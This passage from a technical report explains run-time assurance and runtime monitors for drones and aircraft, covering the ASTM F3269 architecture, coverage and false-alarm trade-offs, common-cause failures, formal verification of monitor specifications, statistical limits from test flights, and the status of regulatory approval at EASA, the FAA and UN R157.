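Research on other kinds of drone monitor shows how engineers could measure detection rates. *Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* (2025) combines 44 rules extracted from data with five learned models. In a simulator, the combined monitor detected an average of 93.84 percent of anomalies across six types of fault, including engine failure and heavy wind. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) tests a detector of damaged rotor blades on each of 18 flights in turn, after training it on the other 17. Its results remain highly uncertain because there were so few flights.

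Keeping whole flights separate matters because neighbouring readings are similar. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which covers camera-based landing, separates its training and validation images by runway for the same reason. A handwritten formula also needs this precaution if engineers choose its thresholds from flight logs, as Adolf and colleagues did. Testing the formula on those same logs would make it look more reliable than it is.

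## What monitoring adds to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A monitor can support three different claims in it, and each claim needs evidence that the monitor can't supply:

| Claim | What it needs besides the monitor's verdict |
|---|---|
| This run met the specification. | A specification that expresses the real requirement, monitor code that matches it, and signals accurate enough for the margin |
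| The monitor will catch faults in operation. | All of the above, known rates of missed faults and false alarms, a response that still works when the alarm comes, and sensor data that the fault hasn't also corrupted |
| The system is safe. | All of the above, a hazard analysis showing that the requirements cover every serious danger, and an estimate of the remaining risk to people |

If the log is accurate, a score of 0.45 metres is good evidence that one simulated ship landing met its formula, but weak evidence that a live monitor would catch a bad descent in time for the helicopter to climb away. The formula also has no condition on fuel, so a helicopter could meet it with its tanks almost empty.

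### From Simplex to ASTM F3269-21

Catching faults in operation requires both a verdict and a response, which run-time assurance combines. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the idea to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues described for control systems in 1998. Simplex pairs a high-performance controller with a simpler, more trustworthy one that takes over when the first misbehaves. In 2001, Lui Sha described this as using simplicity to control complexity.

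The standards organisation ASTM International published its first standard on the method in 2017. The second edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), divides the system into five parts:

- The complex function does the normal work. It can be any function that lacks the evidence aviation standards demand, such as a neural network or a component from the car industry.
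- The input manager checks incoming data before the monitor and the recovery function use them.
- The safety monitor evaluates the complex function's output, the aircraft's behaviour, or both.
- The recovery function provides a trusted alternative output that should keep the aircraft safe.
- The switch passes on whichever output the monitor has selected, and always exactly one.

The complex function can even be a person, as with the automatic ground collision avoidance system on US Air Force F-16s. ASTM uses this type of system as an example. The pilot flies normally until impact is imminent, then an autopilot pulls the aircraft away and returns control when the flight path is clear.

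In run-time assurance, only the complex function may lack the usual evidence. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the other parts need the same level of assurance that the complex function would have needed without them. If failure of the complex function could be catastrophic, those parts must meet the most demanding level. Run-time assurance therefore shifts the need for evidence to parts that should be simpler, and engineers can later improve the complex function with less re-approval. ASTM warns designers not to use the method as a substitute for good design of the complex function.

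### Whether recovery is still possible

ASTM's standard uses two limits. The outer one, the *predefined bounds*, marks the edge of safe behaviour, and crossing it means the run-time assurance system has failed. The inner one, the *trigger threshold*, is where the monitor switches to recovery. The gap between them has to allow for the whole delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

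Suppose a helicopter descends towards the ship at 2 metres per second while a wave lifts the deck at 1 metre per second. The monitor and engines take one second to respond, and the helicopter can then accelerate upwards at 2 metres per second squared. The gap shrinks by 3 metres during the delay and by another 2.25 metres before the helicopter starts to pull away. If the alarm comes 5 metres above the deck, the helicopter hits the deck even though the alarm was correct. Below 5.25 metres, the design needs a different recovery, such as completing the landing.

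ASTM defines *coverage* as the set of operating points at which both a working monitor and a working recovery function exist. If *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on are the sets of points that each recovery function can handle, and *M*₁, *M*₂ and so on are those that each monitor can handle, then

coverage = (*R*₁ ∪ *R*₂ ∪ …) ∩ (*M*₁ ∪ *M*₂ ∪ …)

The designer must ensure that the aircraft uses the system only within this set. But the formula doesn't check whether the available recovery handles the hazard that the monitor detects. For example, it could count a point in a flight as covered when the monitor can detect a geofence breach but the recovery function handles only engine failure. ASTM separately requires the monitor to select a suitable recovery, so a more careful designer would calculate coverage for each hazard.

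A simplified specification in Schirmer's thesis has a gap of this kind. Under it, the aircraft brakes if a take-off goes wrong, releases a parachute after a geofence breach above 100 metres, and goes around if a landing goes wrong. But if the aircraft crosses the geofence at 60 metres in cruise flight, no recovery is triggered, even though the monitor has detected the breach.

### The cost of a false alarm

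Triggering recovery earlier leaves more room for it to work but causes more false alarms. ASTM recommends choosing a threshold with an acceptable false-alarm rate and writing that rate into the aircraft's requirements. It also recommends preventing rapid switching between the complex function and recovery. For example, a monitor could return control to the complex function only after the aircraft has been back within the threshold for five seconds.

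An acceptable false-alarm rate depends on how dangerous the recovery is. Suppose a cargo drone crosses its geofence on 100 of every million flights, and each crossing has a 1 in 20 chance of injuring someone if nothing stops the drone. Without a monitor, that makes five injuries per million flights. Now suppose a monitor catches 99 of the 100 crossings but also raises 1,000 false alarms, and every alarm triggers an emergency descent that has a 1 in 100 chance of injuring someone. The roughly 1,100 descents would cause about 11 injuries, more than double the number without the monitor. With these figures, the monitor would reduce injuries only if it raised fewer than about 400 false alarms per million flights.

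### ALAADy and the SORA risk assessment

DLR's ALAADy project used run-time assurance to argue that a whole operation was safe. European rules divide drone flights into three categories: "open" for low-risk flights, "specific" for riskier ones, and "certified" for those with risks similar to crewed aviation. In the specific category, the operator has to use a risk assessment to show that the operation is safe. One accepted method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), developed by an international group of aviation authorities.

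Under SORA, the risk to people on the ground depends on population density and the size of the aircraft, and the risk to other aircraft depends on airspace and traffic. Higher risk means stricter requirements for the aircraft, the operator and the procedures.

SORA also divides the space around the planned flight into zones. The aircraft should stay in the *flight geography*. If it enters the surrounding *contingency volume*, the operator starts a contingency procedure. If it leaves the contingency volume too, an emergency procedure has to bring it down within the *ground risk buffer*.

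ALAADy's cargo aircraft would fly low over unpopulated land, beyond the operator's sight. Navigation, mission management and flight control together form the complex function. An RTLola monitor checks the geofence, the flight path, the aircraft's stability and its connection to the remote crew. The monitor can hand control to a safety pilot or end the flight. ASTM's standard includes this design in an appendix.

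With this design, the safety case has to show that if navigation or control fails, the aircraft will come down where it is unlikely to hurt anyone. It doesn't have to show that they almost never fail. The argument depends on a reliable monitor, a termination system that works in the permitted weather, a large enough buffer, and ground that is actually empty. It failed in ALAADy's simulation when strong wind carried the gyrocopter beyond the buffer after a correct alarm. The argument wouldn't work in this form for a passenger aircraft, because ending the flight would endanger the people on board.

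### Faults that deceive the vehicle and the monitor

Because navigation is part of ALAADy's complex function, the monitor needs a position that a navigation fault can't corrupt. If the monitor and the navigation system used the same satellite position and it was wrong by 30 metres, the aircraft could cross the fence while the monitor still placed it inside. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, a single fault that defeats both a function and its safeguard.

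The ship landing has the same weakness if the controller and the monitor both receive the ship's position by radio. If the ship is moving at 5 metres per second, a one-second delay puts the calculated hold point 5 metres behind the correct one. The monitor uses the same delayed position, so it could give the helicopter a perfect score for holding in the wrong place.

Perception errors can be even harder to detect, because the trace contains only the objects that the vehicle has perceived. A monitor for the safe-distance rule checks the distance to each detected vehicle. If the car fails to detect the truck ahead, the monitor has no distance to check, and the verdict is true. DLR's lidar check has the same weakness when the network misses a person. Testing for such errors requires an independent record of what was there, such as video from a drone above the road.

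Faults that affect both a function and its monitor can dominate the risk even when they are rare. Suppose a complex function fails dangerously once in 10,000 flight hours, and its monitor and recovery fail once in 1,000 activations. If these failures are independent, an accident occurs about once in ten million hours. But if one in 100 of the function's failures has a cause that also makes the monitor miss the failure, accidents become 11 times as frequent, or about one every 900,000 hours. Making the monitor's own hardware and software perfect would then reduce the risk by less than a tenth.

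ASTM's input manager offers some protection because it has to check all data for consistency, for example by comparing independent measurements with a model of how the aircraft moves. Such a check would catch a sudden jump in position more easily than a slow drift. The standard also allows, but doesn't require, several monitors with different methods and inputs.

### Errors in the specification

Even with perfect data, a monitor can give wrong results if its specification is wrong. SpecVerifier, the tool that exposed the reversed fuel warning, checks for such errors. Engineers write *assumptions* about the inputs and *assertions*, Schirmer's term for statements that should always be true. The tool then tries to prove that the assertions hold whenever the assumptions do.

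For the fuel warning, the assumption is that every reading is positive and lower than the one before. One assertion is that the current fuel never exceeds the starting fuel. Another is that once the level falls below half, it stays below half.

A flight can contain any number of readings, so the tool uses induction:

1. At the start of the flight, it checks the assertions where earlier readings don't exist and default values replace them.
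2. For a step in the middle, it takes the assertions as true at neighbouring steps and proves them at this one.
3. At the end, it checks the steps where the specification refers to later values that never arrive.

The solver Z3 handles each check and returns a counterexample if an assertion can fail.

The corrected specification calculates the fuel level as the current fuel divided by the starting fuel. The level is 1 at the first reading, so there is no warning. At any later step, the assertions guarantee that the starting fuel was at least as large as the previous reading, which was positive. The new reading is lower, so the level falls and, once below half, stays there. With the reversed formula, "below half" was true at take-off and became false later, which contradicts the assertion.

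The ten DLR specifications that Schirmer checked had 50 assertions between them.

| What the specification covered | What the tool found |
|---|---|
| Motion sensors | a wrong default value and a division by zero |
| Navigation | a missing absolute value |
| Flight control, including fuel | wrong comparisons with thresholds |
| Mission management | a missing condition and a wrong default value |
| Choice between two sensors | both selected when each had exactly 50 percent of the trust |

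The motion-sensor specification was meant to report a frozen sensor after six equal readings, but it used zero for readings that didn't yet exist, so a first reading of exactly zero set off the alarm immediately. After corrections, the tool proved all the assertions, and the solver answered every query within seconds.

How useful a proof is depends on its assertions. For the frozen sensor, the assumption is that every reading differs from the last, and the assertion is that the alarm stays off. Proving this rules out one kind of false alarm, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would also pass. The engineer must also assert that six equal readings set off the alarm.

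The assumptions can also fail in an emergency. For the specification with three recoveries, the tool proves that the monitor never orders two at once, but the proof assumes that the aircraft never crosses the geofence while landing. If wind pushes the aircraft across the fence above 100 metres during a landing approach, the monitor could order both a parachute and a go-around. A fixed order of priority, which ASTM requires when several recovery functions are available, would prevent this without relying on the assumption. Schirmer also describes how to check the assumptions in flight and start checking the assertions when an assumption fails.

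The tool sometimes rejects a correct specification. In one example, a running total always stays at zero, and the engineer asserts that it never exceeds 100. The induction step fails because it allows a previous total of 95, which satisfies the assertion but can never occur, and adding 10 to that total breaks the limit. Asserting the tighter limit of 10 would let the proof succeed.

This verification is separate from proving that the monitor's code matches its specification. For RTLola monitors in Rust, another tool proves that match for each generated program. It would have accepted the reversed fuel formula, because the code would still have matched the specification. A strong safety case needs both proofs. It also needs someone who understands the aircraft to confirm that the assertions express what the aircraft should do, since neither proof checks this.

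### What clean flights can show

Suppose every landing has the same probability *p* of violating the specification, independently of the others. The chance that *n* landings all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that still gives this result at least a 5 percent chance is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

This is the upper limit on the violation rate with 95 percent confidence:

| Landings without a violation | Upper limit on the violation rate |
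|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single violation in 300 landings raises the limit from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

The limit applies only to landings under the same conditions, so 300 landings in calm weather give no limit for storms. Changing the controller can make the earlier landings irrelevant. Missed violations also weaken the result. If the monitor detects only 80 percent of violations, 300 landings with no reported violation limit the true rate to about 1.25 percent. If a shared sensor fault hides all violations of one type, the landings give no limit for that type.

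Aircraft need far lower failure rates than such tests can establish. Baumeister and colleagues give Volocopter's target as one failure per billion flight hours. Showing this by flying alone would take about three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years. Aviation therefore relies heavily on evidence about how engineers design and check each part. Volocopter's engineers need the same kind of evidence for the monitor, because it is also critical to safety.

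Run-time assurance can make the testing easier. If a complex function fails once in 10,000 hours, its monitor and recovery can fail as often as once in 100,000 activations and still meet the target, provided the failures are independent. Testing for that rate takes about 300,000 successful activations, which is impossible in flight but feasible in simulation. The result would depend on whether the simulator reproduces the real failures, including those that affect both the function and its monitor or recovery.

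### Where approval stands in late 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still developing its rules for machine learning. In November 2025, it opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA presents them as a response to the EU's AI Act and a possible basis for other areas of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would build the general framework into the rules for each area. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, described the agency in September as still moving towards such requirements.

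EASA also publishes technical guidance in a concept paper, and in June it released a proposed third issue, open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The proposed issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. According to Schirmer, EASA's roadmap sets 2035 as the target for the first approval of machine learning beyond assistance functions.

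In a conference paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they will detect declining performance, changes in data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. It also expects evidence about training data, robustness and the link to the aircraft's safety assessment, and a runtime monitor can't replace that evidence. EASA warns that merely putting a human "in the loop" isn't enough. ASTM allows a person to act as the recovery function, so a safety case that relies on a remote pilot should show that the pilot can respond in time.

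The FAA has been involved in run-time assurance through ASTM. Mike Vukas, an FAA software specialist and one of Nagarajan's co-authors, contributed an example to the standard. In the example, an autopilot keeps learning in flight, a monitor can switch to a recovery function, and the pilot can disengage the autopilot. An example from one specialist doesn't amount to FAA approval of such a system. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes systems that stop learning before approval from those that keep learning in service, and favours starting with lower-risk uses. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reported in June 2026 that leaders of the two agencies would regularly review their work on certification and flight-deck automation.

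The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have worked since 2019 on joint guidance for aircraft systems that use machine learning, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. As of August 2025, they planned to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE lists a supporting report on what the guidance lacks for reinforcement learning as a draft due in June 2027.

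UN Regulation No. 157, which has covered automated lane keeping in cars since 2021, requires manufacturers to monitor safety-related incidents in service and report critical ones to the approval authority. Some of its requirements are precise enough to become atomic propositions. For example, when another vehicle cuts in, the car must under defined conditions avoid a crash if the time to collision exceeds *v*/12 + 0.35 seconds, where *v* is the closing speed in metres per second. The UN's more general method for assessing automated driving combines simulation, track and road tests, audits and in-service monitoring.

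ASTM's requirements, EASA's September paper and the UN regulation do not call for a formal specification. Schirmer and colleagues found the same in the aviation standards they compared, which state what a monitor must achieve but not how engineers should build it. Applicants can still use formal methods as evidence, and a supplement to DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, has explained how since 2011.

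Applicants who use a formula must also justify the tools that produced the monitor. EASA's September paper applies this principle to AI tools. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it needs qualification if a safety-related activity relies on that output unchecked.
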